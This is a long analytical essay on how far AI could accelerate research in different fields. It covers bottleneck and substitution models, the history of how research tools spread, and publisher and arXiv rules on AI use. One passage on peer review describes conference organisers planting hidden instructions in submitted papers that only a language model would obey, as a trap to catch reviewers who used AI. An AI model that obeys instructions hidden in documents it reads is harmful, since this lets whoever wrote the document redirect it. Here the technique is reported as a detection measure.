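The first column is close to what the bottleneck formula gives. Anthropic estimates that AI could take over between 27% and 52% of research hours. If those shares belong to the lowest and highest fields, and AI's time costs nothing, their output would rise to 1.37 and 2.08 times its current level. In the model, the arts have the lowest figure, 1.35, and statistics has the highest.

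In the second scenario, computer science passes 4, the formula's limit for a field where AI does three quarters of the work. AI presumably does more than three quarters of the work in computer science, where the tasks it does best are common, and less in other fields.

The arts change rank most as AI improves. With present AI they gain less than chemistry, but in the third scenario Anthropic puts the arts and humanities among the fields that gain 15 to 16 times. Historians do little physical work, but AI scores badly on their tasks because so much depends on interpretation, which is hard to train AI to do when a computer can't easily check the answers. Better AI could therefore close the gap between history and statistics. Chemistry would fall behind both unless laboratory work also became faster.

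The maximum of 16 comes from assumptions about cost. Anthropic priced an hour of a researcher's time at $95 and an hour of an agent's at $30, and assumed that an agent needs 0.2 hours to do one hour of a researcher's work. That makes $95 worth of work cost $6, a ratio of 15.8. If AI cost half as much, the maximum would double.

### Why the laboratory figure is above 2.5

Three to four times the output exceeds the formula's limit for a field with 40% physical work, and the cost of AI should lower the result further. If every finding still needed the same mix of bench work and desk work, the same budget would yield 1/(0.4 + 0.6 × 6/95), or about 2.3 times the output.

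The likeliest reason for the higher figure is that the model lets scientists change the mix. When analysis and planning become cheap, a chemist can do much more of both and choose experiments more carefully, so that each finding takes less work at the bench. Economists usually describe this kind of trade with the following equation:

G = [h + (1 − h) × c^(1 − σ)]^(−1/(1 − σ))

G is the multiple of output on the same budget, h is the physical share of the work, and c is the cost of AI relative to a person, here 6/95. The elasticity σ measures how easily physical work and other work can replace each other. At σ = 0 they can't, and G is the 2.3 just calculated. As σ approaches 1, G approaches 5.2. At σ = 0.5, G is 3.3, which is within Anthropic's range, and each finding needs about 55% as much bench work as before and 2.2 times as much other work.

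The value of 0.5 is reconstructed from the published costs and results, and Anthropic may have used a different one. Some of the excess could also come from AI helping with physical tasks, for instance by planning them. If that help cut the hours these tasks take by a quarter, the fixed-mix figure would rise from 2.3 to 2.9. In either case, the formula's limit of 2.5 applies to a laboratory that keeps working in the same way, and the higher figure applies to one that gets more from each hour at the bench.

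How easily simulation and planning can replace lab work or observation surely varies within a field. In drug research, a team looking for a molecule that binds to a protein can simulate thousands of candidates and make only the best few, but a team measuring how often a known drug causes liver damage has to observe roughly the same number of patients however well it plans.

### What the scenarios assume

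Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios rather than forecasts. The first scenario assumes that everyone uses AI wherever it would help, which is far from true. All three assume that the research budget stays constant and that people do the physical work. According to Radar Digital, they also don't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses that AI produces.

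Leaving out materials makes the potential gains in laboratory sciences look too large. Suppose a chemistry group spends a fifth of its budget on reagents and instruments and needs the same amount for every finding. Of each $100, $20 goes on materials and $32 on physical labour, so even free and instant AI leaves $52 of costs. With a fixed mix of work, the group's maximum gain is then 1.9 times, rather than the 2.5 times calculated without materials.

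The quality of AI's hypotheses could raise or lower the figures. If its ideas are worse than a good scientist's, more bench time will go to failed experiments, and if they are better, the field could make more discoveries with the same number of experiments. Output in the model also isn't the same as acceleration as the term is used here, because the model includes no check that the additional findings hold up.

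### Steps that run on their own clock

The task method counts working time and leaves out waiting time. A cell culture that grows for three weeks may need only a few hours of a technician's time. An application to an ethics committee may take two days to write, and the committee may take six weeks to answer. AI could halve the writing time, but the project would then start only one day sooner.

Waiting limits a field less when projects can run side by side. A laboratory that studies ageing can follow ten groups of mice at once, so it may publish ten results in the time one would take. But an experiment that depends on an earlier one has to wait for the earlier mice to grow old, which takes two to three years. A field can therefore produce many more results without speeding up discoveries that build on one another.

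The length of a clinical trial often depends on how long it takes for enough events, such as heart attacks, to occur. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis's hope of cutting the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks, but faster design would not shorten this wait. Suppose a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks needs 500 heart attacks for a reliable comparison. With 10,000 volunteers and a risk of 2% a year, that takes two and a half years. AI could halve the time by picking out volunteers with a 4% risk, though doctors would then know less about how the drug works in healthier people.

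Researchers also have to wait for institutions to approve some of their work. In the United States, ethics boards review most studies of people, and animal care committees review most work on vertebrates before it can begin. In Britain, animal researchers need a project licence from the Home Office. Getting access to data can be just as slow. The bodies that hold health or tax records often judge each request separately, and many let researchers analyse the records only on a secure system, where an outside company's model may not be available. If AI makes applications easier to write, committees will receive more of them, and waits could lengthen unless the committees get more staff or use AI themselves.

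The time cells take to grow and the time approvals take both count as bottlenecks in a forecast, but approval delays can disappear much faster if governments and universities decide to remove them. A government could immediately cut a six-week approval to one week by changing a rule, but no rule change can make cells grow faster.

### The backlog and automated laboratories

Testing already shows signs of falling behind. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues for Google reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI's output and a shift towards safer questions. Codreanu's team concludes that the bottleneck is moving from computation to physical experiments and validation.

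If a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and AI raises the number it proposes from 10 to 25, 180 untested ideas will pile up in a year. Most of them may not be worth testing, so the backlog doesn't measure lost discoveries. AI's ability to choose which ideas to test first matters more. If one idea in ten used to work and better selection raises that to one in five, the laboratory makes twice as many discoveries with the same equipment. This is the substitution that could take laboratory sciences past 2.5. A shift towards safer questions would also raise the success rate, but the discoveries might matter less.

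Automated laboratories would reduce the share of physical work left to people. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots and AI running experiments around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. A robot that runs all 168 hours of the week works about four times as long as a person who works 40. If physical work makes up 40% of a field's hours and robots took over half of it, the limit in the bottleneck formula would rise from 2.5 to 5.

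The gain would vary a lot between laboratory fields. Robots are well suited to repeating a standard procedure with small changes, as battery researchers do when they try many mixtures. They can't make tumours grow or mice age any faster. Robots also break down, as Sisson's title suggests, so people would still have to do some of the work. Zitnik adds that an AI running experiments has to learn from feedback that is sparse, late and noisy, and imagines scientists choosing the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

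### What low use of AI can mean

If chemists use AI less than statisticians, they may be slow to adopt it or have less use for it. Anthropic's scores for how well AI does each research task can help separate these explanations. The fifth of tasks that AI does best make up twice as large a share of ordinary Claude sessions as of research time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. The fifth it does worst, which includes most physical tasks, hardly appears. Business Science Daily reports that fields with higher scores also use AI more.

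In Anthropic's survey, scientists rated generating ideas and gathering data as the most important tasks for discovery, but each makes up a smaller share of Claude sessions than of research time. People who want help with a task but don't use AI for it probably have reasons other than habit or distaste. On Claude Science, the specialist version, generating ideas makes up about 8% of sessions, roughly in line with the time scientists spend on it. This suggests that the general product was part of the obstacle, though scientists who choose a specialist tool may just be more eager to try AI for ideas.

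The link between scores and use is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model produced the scores, and it may have learned what AI is good at partly from text about what people use AI for. The link also reflects which tasks people use AI for most, not how much they use it overall. If a field that distrusts AI used it for only a tenth of what it could, but started with the most suitable tasks, the correlation would be just as strong. The session data also leave out people whom friction keeps from using Claude at all.

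The differences in AI use between fields seem too large for AI's ability alone to explain. In the field where AI could do the most, it could take over 52% of research hours, about 1.4 times the median of 38%. Yet computer scientists are overrepresented by a factor of 2.8 in sessions on ordinary Claude and 7.6 on Claude Code. A small advantage may turn an occasional user into a daily one, and Claude Code is made for people who program, so some of this overrepresentation would arise even without barriers to adoption in other fields, though probably not all of it.

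Better evidence of friction comes from comparing people who do similar work in different disciplines. In Anthropic's earlier survey of quantitative social scientists, economists were about ten times as likely as education researchers to use a coding agent regularly, although both groups analyse data with statistical software. Part of that gap may reflect how much code each group writes. A cleaner comparison would measure how often each group uses AI per hour spent on a single SciNet task, such as running a regression. AI's ability to do the task would be nearly the same for both groups, so most of the remaining difference would come from friction.

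## How fast earlier research tools spread

Education researchers may use coding agents less than economists do only because economists started earlier. If so, the gap will close. Some evidence on how long that takes comes from economists and sociologists, who have tracked how several older tools spread among researchers and how one kind of seed spread among farmers.

### The shape of the curve

Most studies of diffusion use the logistic equation:

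S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

S(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted a technology by year t, and K is the ceiling, the share who will ever adopt it. The midpoint t₀ is the year when adoption reaches half of K, r sets how fast adoption grows, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Adoption grows slowly at first because newcomers have few users to copy. It grows fastest at the midpoint, then slows as fewer eventual adopters remain.

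The time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, K, depends only on r. Adoption passes 10% of K (ln 9)/r years before the midpoint and 90% the same number of years after it, so the rise takes 2(ln 9)/r years, or about 4.4/r. That is about 9 years if r is 0.5 a year and about 3 years if r is 1.5.

The logistic equation doesn't explain how adoption begins, because somebody has to go first with no user to copy. The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, adds a term for this:

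dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so S = K × F, and dF/dt is the rate at which F rises. The coefficient p measures outside influences such as news or a free offer, and q measures the influence of existing users on everyone else. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve with r = q.

An AI company that gives researchers free access raises p, while q depends more on colleagues showing each other what works. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, half the eventual users will have adopted after 6.6 years. Tripling p cuts this to 3.9 years, but the time between 10% and 90% adoption falls only from 9.5 years to 7.3. Free access therefore does more to start adoption early than to speed up the later stages.

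### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

While S is far below K, the logistic curve is almost identical to exponential growth, K × e^(r(t − t₀)). K and t₀ then affect the data only through one combined number, so the data can't determine either one separately. The table compares a technology that will stop at 20% of users (with r = 0.9) with one that will reach 90% (with r = 0.8).

| Year | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 90% |
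|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 19.4% |
| 6 | 18.4% | 52.0% |
| 8 | 19.7% | 78.4% |

A survey with a two-point margin of error couldn't detect a difference in adoption of these two technologies before the fourth year. The one with the lower ceiling is slightly ahead for the first two years.

The same problem affects the best recent figures on coding agents, because two observations aren't enough to establish how many people will eventually use them. Regular use among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys doubled from about 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. If everyone will eventually use an agent, r is about 1.7 a year and the climb from 10% to 90% of eventual users takes 2.6 years. If only half ever will, r is about 3.1, the climb takes 1.4 years, and adoption is already close to its limit.

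### Hybrid corn

Much of the economics of diffusion began with research on hybrid corn, a cross between different parent lines that yields more than ordinary corn. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to its adoption in American states and farming districts, which reduced the differences between places to a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. He then looked for the causes of each difference.

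Farmers in parts of Iowa and Illinois had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that share until after 1948. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) showed that southern farmers had mostly been waiting for seed. A hybrid suited to one growing season does badly in another, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Seed companies started where they could sell the most, and southern experiment stations produced little of importance before the mid-1940s.

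Once good hybrid seed was on sale, how fast farmers adopted it depended largely on profit. Hybrids yielded 15% to 20% more almost everywhere, but a 20% gain is ten bushels an acre on land that yields 50 and only four on land that yields 20. Differences in the gain per acre and in the acres of corn per farm explained much of the variation in speed. Griliches argued that a more profitable innovation should spread faster because people have a stronger incentive to adopt it and, in an uncertain business, need less time to notice the gain. Even so, almost no farmer planted his whole crop with hybrids on the first try.

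Profit also explained the ceilings on adoption. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but had levelled off at 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where many farmers would have lost money on them. Griliches expected the ceilings to move if breeders produced better hybrids. He also had some reservations about a curve in which adoption depends only on time, and in his thesis he had tried one that tied adoption directly to profitability. That version suits AI better, because AI improves every few months.

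Griliches's findings imply that fields where AI saves the most work should adopt it fastest, and that some fields are late because they don't yet have a tool that suits them. The findings are less helpful for understanding friction. He tried and failed to explain differences between states by farmers' standard of living, and he suspected that differences in personality and education average out over a large area. Differences between disciplines don't average out in this way, because historians and economists choose different training and learn different standards of evidence. Griliches also admitted that poor farmers and poor corn land were found together so often that he could hardly separate their effects.

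### Academic networks

BITNET, an early computer network for universities, began in May 1981 with the City University of New York and Yale. *The Diffusion of IT in Higher Education* (Winkler, Levin and Stephan, 2009) traced its spread through 1,348 American institutions. By October 1990, 31% had joined. The share was 81% among research universities and medical schools, 25% among institutions that taught up to master's level and 13% among liberal arts colleges. The internet replaced BITNET before adoption could level off.

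All of the 1,348 institutions had registered an internet domain name by June 2006, about 21 years after the first did. Liberal arts colleges lagged in 1990, and a forecaster at the time might have concluded that they had little use for networks, but they eventually reached the same level of adoption as the others.

Profit explains the spread of BITNET less well than that of corn. Higher-ranked institutions joined sooner, but Winkler and colleagues cite a study of electrical engineering by Agrawal and Goldfarb in which mid-ranked research universities gained the most publications from the network. Researchers at top universities already had good colleagues nearby. Those universities probably joined first because they had computer centres and staff to run the connection. A field can likewise adopt AI early because it has programmers, even if another field would gain more.

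The gap between disciplines in basic network use closed as well. Barjak (2006) reports that virtually all scientists in industrialised countries were using e-mail and the web by then. Scientists still differed in how they used these tools. Walsh, Kucker and colleagues (2000) surveyed 333 scientists in four disciplines for *Connecting minds* and found that network communication was central to scientific work but that its use still varied by field.

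### Preprints in physics and biology

Preprints show how long such a difference can last. High-energy physicists had been sending drafts to paper clearinghouses since the 1970s, and from 1991 they could post them on the electronic server that became arXiv. By 2000, most high-energy physicists posted a paper there when they submitted it to a journal, while molecular biologists still shared drafts only within small circles and relied on journals to reach everyone else.

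Posting a file was as easy for a biologist as for a physicist, so many people expected biologists to follow. Paul Ginsparg, who built the physics server, predicted in 1999 that they would move to a unified archive within one to two decades. Kling and McKim (2000) disagreed in *Not Just a Matter of Time*, arguing that each field's ways of communicating depend on how it organises its work and whom it trusts, and that these change much more slowly than technology. High-energy physicists shared a handful of particle detectors and worked in teams that could exceed 400 people from 30 institutions. Many members of such a team had presumably read a draft critically before anyone outside saw it. A biology laboratory with ten members had fewer people to check a draft, and several rivals who could read it once it was posted.

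Both sides were partly right. Biologists got a large preprint server of their own, bioRxiv, in 2013, well within Ginsparg's two decades but 22 years after physicists got theirs. Many biologists now use it, but posting preprints is still far less common in biology than in high-energy physics.

Although biologists were slow to adopt preprints, by 2000 they were depositing gene sequences and protein structures in shared databases, and many molecular biology journals required this before publishing a paper. Unlike preprints, which bypassed journals, the databases worked alongside them. A field can therefore adopt one tool quickly and resist another with similar technical demands, depending on whether the tool fits the way the field gives researchers credit.

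### AlphaFold

Biologists adopted AlphaFold with little resistance. Google DeepMind published the most successful version in 2021 and later released predicted structures for over 200 million proteins. According to *Introductory Notes*, an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have now used them. DeepMind had already done the computing, so biologists could look up a structure as easily as an entry in the databases they already used. They also didn't have to change the field's customs, since they could treat a prediction as a lead and still test it in the laboratory.

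The 3.3 million figure isn't a diffusion curve, because it isn't compared with the number of potential users and it counts someone who looked up one protein the same as someone who relies on the predictions daily. It also isn't split by field, and the number of potential users presumably depends on the field, since an ecologist who counts birds has no need for protein structures however easy they are to find.

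### How machine learning spread

The closest precedent for today's AI is the earlier spread of machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) searched the abstracts of roughly 80 million papers in 20 fields for AI terms. Between 1985 and 2022, the share of papers with these terms rose about thirteenfold, to nearly 9%. The share grew by an average of just over 7% a year, although most of the rise came late.

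They also checked whether AI papers were spreading across each field's journals or collecting in a few specialist ones. They used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if every journal in a field has the same proportion of AI papers and 1 if a single journal has them all. Concentration fell in every field, particularly fast in the last decade. But as AI papers appeared in more of a field's journals, they became more like AI papers in computer science and less like the rest of the field's work. The number of AI papers in a field can therefore rise steadily while most of its researchers work as before.

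Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, followed 80 narrower fields from 2000 to 2022 and found that AI adoption accelerated in nearly all of them from the early 2010s. About 35% of the three million papers they studied involved AI, but that share is a poor guide to AI use across science as a whole, because they deliberately included fields where AI was already common. They suggest that some fields lag because of culture, scarce data, weak computing facilities or tools that don't suit their questions, but they couldn't measure any of these.

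#### Mentioning AI and using it

Keyword searches are an imperfect measure of how many researchers use AI. They count a philosopher who criticises automated sentencing without using AI, and they can miss a radiologist who uses a neural network to outline tumours but doesn't mention AI in the abstract. Duede and colleagues included critical discussion because they were measuring every kind of engagement with AI. Counts of a single phrase are an even less precise measure of use. Jedlička (2026) reports in *Quo Vadis?* that the number of articles containing "artificial intelligence" in the Nature group's journals rose more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, which reflects both the use of AI and the attention it receives.

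Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, tried to count only the use of AI in 227 million works from 46 fields. They had a language model extract the sentences on methods from each abstract and then decide whether any of the methods was AI. People checked 911 abstracts and found that about 86% of the works the model had labelled as using AI did use it, and that the model had identified 98% of the works that used AI.

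In 2024, AI methods appeared in 10.7% of works that reported any method in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. Individual fields ranged from 23.5% in computer science to below 1% in education and in the arts and humanities. The physical sciences and engineering had reached about 1% in the 1990s, so on this measure the arts and humanities are about thirty years behind them.

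The share is growing faster in relative terms in fields that adopted late. From 2005 to 2024 it rose twentyfold in medicine and twelvefold in the arts and humanities. It rose at least fourfold in every field except control and systems engineering, an early adopter, where it nearly tripled. But the gap between early and late fields has kept widening in percentage points because the late fields started from tiny shares. This is normal when several fields are on the lower part of their adoption curves, whether their ceilings are the same or very different.

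Castro-Torres and colleagues also compared abstracts with full texts for about 348,000 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*:

| Domain | AI use found in abstracts | AI use found in full texts |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Life sciences | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Medical sciences | 1.5% | 4.5% |

Abstracts omit most uses of AI, and a larger share in the social sciences than in the physical sciences. The physical sciences lead the social sciences by a factor of 2.1 in abstracts but only 1.5 in full texts, so studies of abstracts probably exaggerate the gap. But *PLOS ONE* favours quantitative work, and the team didn't check the full-text results for false positives.

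Abstracts also seem to exaggerate growth. The share of *PLOS ONE* articles that mention AI in the abstract roughly quadrupled, from 1.1% in the years up to 2019 to 4.6% in 2020–2024, while the share that mention it in the full text only about doubled, from 5.6% to 12.4%. Castro-Torres and colleagues think authors have settled on standard ways to report AI methods. Authors may also have learned that mentioning AI in an abstract attracts readers. Either way, some of the growth in earlier counts comes from researchers naming AI methods they were already using.

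Mathematics was one of only two fields without clear exponential growth. Machine learning had offered mathematicians little because they seldom have large datasets, but language models can write proofs, as Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis showed. How quickly a field adopted one kind of AI can therefore be a bad guide to how quickly it will adopt the next.

### The case for speed limits

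Narayanan and Kapoor base much of *AI as Normal Technology* on cases like these. They argue that better methods, however quickly they appear, do little to shorten the later steps, from product development to the reorganisation of work. Developers of products for risky settings also have to gather experience slowly, as self-driving car makers did, because mistakes there can do serious harm.

The electrification of factories shows why reorganisation takes so long. The economic historian Paul David found that about forty years passed between the first power stations in the early 1880s and the surge in factory productivity in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of work instead of lining them up along a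 drive shaft. That usually required a new building and workers with different training.

Machine learning fits this account fairly well. It required programming skill, suitable data and often special hardware, and many researchers had to find a collaborator who had them. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023) studied its adoption across all sciences from 1980 to 2020, focusing on scientists' own skills and the resources they could get through colleagues and institutions.

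### The reply that AI is different

Language models remove several of these obstacles. A researcher with a laptop and an internet connection needs no new equipment and can give instructions in ordinary language. A geneticist who couldn't have set up a neural network in 2015 can now ask an agent to install the software, adapt the code to her data and explain the error messages. The agent supplies part of the expertise she would once have needed from a collaborator. Existing users also get better models without adopting a new tool, whereas farmers had to buy new seed.

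*This Time Is Different* (2026) draws on 4.8 million publications. The number of papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, grew by 33% to 69% a year, compared with 12.5% to 18% for deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most AI advances of the 2010s. Ready-made tools such as ChatGPT were spread more evenly across fields than generative algorithms, which researchers have to build or adapt themselves. The tools had a Gini coefficient of 0.451 and the algorithms 0.656, where 0 is perfectly even. Of the papers on tools, 19.8% had an author from computer science, compared with 37.6% of those on algorithms.

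These results are weaker than they look, because the study counts terms in titles and abstracts. An article about students cheating with ChatGPT counts as a paper on a generative tool, though its author doesn't need a computer scientist to write it. Jedlička cites research by Ding, Lawson and Shapira in which generative AI grew especially fast in education, psychology, the social sciences and the arts, where its effects on society have become a major subject. Some of the evenness must come from papers about those effects.

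The growth rates also look less dramatic as diffusion times. Early in a logistic curve, growth of g a year corresponds to r = ln(1 + g). The range for generative AI then implies 8 to 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, and the range for deep learning implies 26 to 37. Generative AI is therefore spreading about three times as fast as deep learning, but still more slowly than the surveys of coding agents imply, at 1.4 to 2.6 years. Paper counts lag behind use because papers appear long after the work is done, and they miss the many uses of AI that abstracts never mention. I would give the surveys more weight on how quickly individuals take up AI, even though their samples are small and their volunteers keen.

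The low uptake in Anthropic's trial of free coding agents is harder for the optimists to explain. Easy installation evidently removes only some of the obstacles to adoption.

### Which comparisons are fair

The spread of e-mail is a reasonable model for the spread of AI as a personal assistant, because e-mail was cheap and useful in every discipline. AI should spread faster, because a researcher can sign up for a chatbot alone and benefit the same day. E-mail was useless until a researcher's colleagues had it too, and in the 1980s university staff could not use it until their university connected.

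Hybrid corn helps explain what determines how fast a tool spreads, but it is less useful for predicting how fast AI will spread. A farmer could run only one trial a year, and the weather made the result hard to interpret. An economist can test an agent on an old dataset in an afternoon and compare its answer with a known one, so fields where people can check AI's work quickly should have a much higher r than Iowa did. This advantage disappears for tasks whose results take a long time to arrive. A biologist who lets AI choose which drug targets to pursue may wait years to learn whether the choices were good, which is longer than a farmer waited for a harvest.

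AlphaFold is the natural comparison for specialised models that improve one step without changing the rest of a field's routine. Electrification is a good comparison for automated laboratories, where universities will have to buy robots, redesign rooms and retrain technicians, but a poor one for specialised models or data analysis on a laptop.

Preprints are the closest parallel to automation that changes who gets credit or what a field accepts as a finding. The technology was cheap and effective, and physicists had shown its value for years, but biologists still took two decades to begin using it widely. Biologists already had the technical skill to post preprints, so language models don't obviously shorten that kind of delay.

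## Rules of journals, preprint servers and funders

Some journals used to refuse papers that had already appeared online, which gave biologists a good reason not to post preprints. Journals, preprint servers and funders now also have rules about AI, which cover who may be an author, what authors must disclose, whether reviewers may use AI, and how much one person may submit. Hardly any of these rules stop researchers from using AI in the research itself.

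### Who may be an author

Journals in different fields agree almost completely that AI cannot be an author. A few papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release in late 2022, and the large publishers quickly banned the practice. Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, researchers should not list or cite AI as an author. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* has the same rule for its journals, on the grounds that only people can take on the responsibilities of authorship.

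The main argument for banning AI authorship is accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has long required authors to contribute substantially to a study, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to answer for its accuracy. A language model can do the first two, but nobody can discipline it for fraud or expect it to explain missing data years later.

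The ban can also mislead readers about who did the work. If Alpöge submitted the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 to a journal, these rules would keep Claude off the author list, however much of the argument it had supplied. Authors can describe an AI's contribution in the methods or acknowledgements, but this helps only if they do so.

For now, the ban on listing AI as an author takes up almost none of researchers' time. It could limit publication later, because a person has to take responsibility for every paper an agent writes, and checking a paper takes about as long no matter how quickly the agent wrote it. In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose papers show clear signs that nobody checked the AI's output, such as invented references. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes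 a critic who shares the aim but doubts that arXiv can enforce the policy on so many papers.

### What authors must disclose

Disclosure rules differ mainly in how much detail they require. ICMJE (2026), which expanded its guidance on AI in January, asks authors to name the tool they used and its purpose. Royal Society journals can also ask for the prompts and the model's output. Oxford University Press expects book and article authors to disclose any significant use (Heaton, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, 2026), so they have to judge what counts as significant.

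The rules an author faces on using AI often depend more on the publisher than on the field. Elsevier has a single set of *Generative AI policies for journals*, which it revised in August 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). It publishes both the *Journal of Public Economics* and *Advances in Mathematics*, so an economist can face the same rules as a mathematician but different rules from an economist who chooses another publisher. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and thousands of specialist journals, also issued new rules that month. The *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) grade uses of AI by risk and require authors to disclose them.

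Many researchers don't know what these rules require. Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 of them in 2026, and 74% were unclear about what to disclose. Only 36% kept a record of their AI use during a project, so the rest would have to disclose it from memory. Fear also discourages disclosure, since 44% worried that it would lower other people's opinion of their work. One respondent said, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable." Nearly half of the journal authors surveyed did not fully disclose their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026).

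Journals, publishers and funders often don't ask researchers whether they used AI. Of the 1,119 respondents in Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) who had published an article in the previous year, 42% said the journal had asked, 40% said it had not, and 18% weren't sure. The share who weren't asked was 52% for books and 61% for grant applications. Humanities scholars publish more of their work as books, so those who use AI probably face fewer questions about it. But they are also less likely to use it; 35% of respondents in the arts and humanities never use AI in research, compared with 18% in the social sciences and 15% in science, technology and medicine.

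Disclosures are much rarer in published papers than these answers suggest. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found disclosures of AI writing tools in only 76, about 0.1%. Yet 70% of the journals had clear rules on disclosure, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026). The team suspected AI use in about 40 times as many papers as contained a disclosure. The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* reports that most of the suspect papers contained no disclosure, whether or not the journal had a policy. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% by early 2025.

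Authors seem to disclose more when a submission form asks them directly. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters on manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ, two groups of medical journals. Between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use. At JAMA, the most common use disclosed was correcting or refining language. Even these rates are well below the level of use in biomedical abstracts in 2024, when Kobak's team estimated that at least 13.5% had been processed with a language model. The two sets of papers differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

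Disclosure rules therefore don't seem to keep many people from using AI, but the secrecy could slow its spread. A biologist who hides her use of an agent can't show a colleague how to set one up, which weakens the influence of existing users (q in the Bass model). *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026), written by a group of academics, publishers and research-integrity officials, calls for a single standard. Clearer rules would reduce the confusion, but they would do less to reduce the fear, since researchers compete for jobs and grants with the people who read their disclosures.

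### Whether reviewers may use AI

Publishers have changed their rules for reviewers more than their rules for authors. Springer Nature used to tell reviewers, on an earlier page titled *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools. It meant the ban to last while it looked into providing safe tools, according to the wording in the University of Edinburgh's *Here’s what the publishers exactly said about AI use*. Since August 2026, its reviewers have been allowed to use AI if they disclose it and keep manuscripts out of public or unsecured systems. ICMJE similarly tells reviewers not to upload a manuscript to a system that can't assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree.

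Since June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has barred grant reviewers from using AI tools to analyse applications, according to Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*. An unpublished research plan is more sensitive than a finished paper, because a rival who saw it could do the work first.

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning applied two reviewing policies at once: one banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted files that only a language model would follow. They caught about 500 reviewers using AI after agreeing not to, and rejected nearly 500 papers connected with them. Few journals could copy this penalty,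 because their reviewers seldom have a paper under review at the same time.

Without such traps, editors have little idea who is breaking the rules. Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review* reports a survey of about 1,600 academics in 111 countries, in which more than half had used AI while reviewing, often against guidance. Nearly a quarter said they had increased their use. The survey came from the publisher Frontiers, which cited the results when it issued more permissive guidance in April 2026 (Library Learning Space, 2026). The survey shows that a ban alone has little force, but not how much reviewing people have handed over, because "using AI" could mean anything from checking a review's grammar to having a model write all of it.

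### How much one person may submit

arXiv, the preprint server that most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use, has one of the strictest limits on volume. Since 1 October 2026 each person has been able to submit two papers a month and have three active submissions at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's statement on the change, calls it a stopgap while the server improves its moderation and works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it.

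arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth therefore averaged about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five submissions.

arXiv doesn't send papers out for peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each one is a genuine piece of research and belongs in its category. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, on a fairly small group of authors who submit many poor papers and use up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv complains of thin papers with a narrow scope, and of authors who slice one study into several articles.

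The growth is very uneven. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years, while arXiv's total doubled, according to the biologist Avasthi (2026). Gault applies the sixfold figure to all of computer science, which can't be right because computer science already supplied more than a third of arXiv's papers in 2024. Six times a third of 20,569 is more than the whole server received in September 2026.

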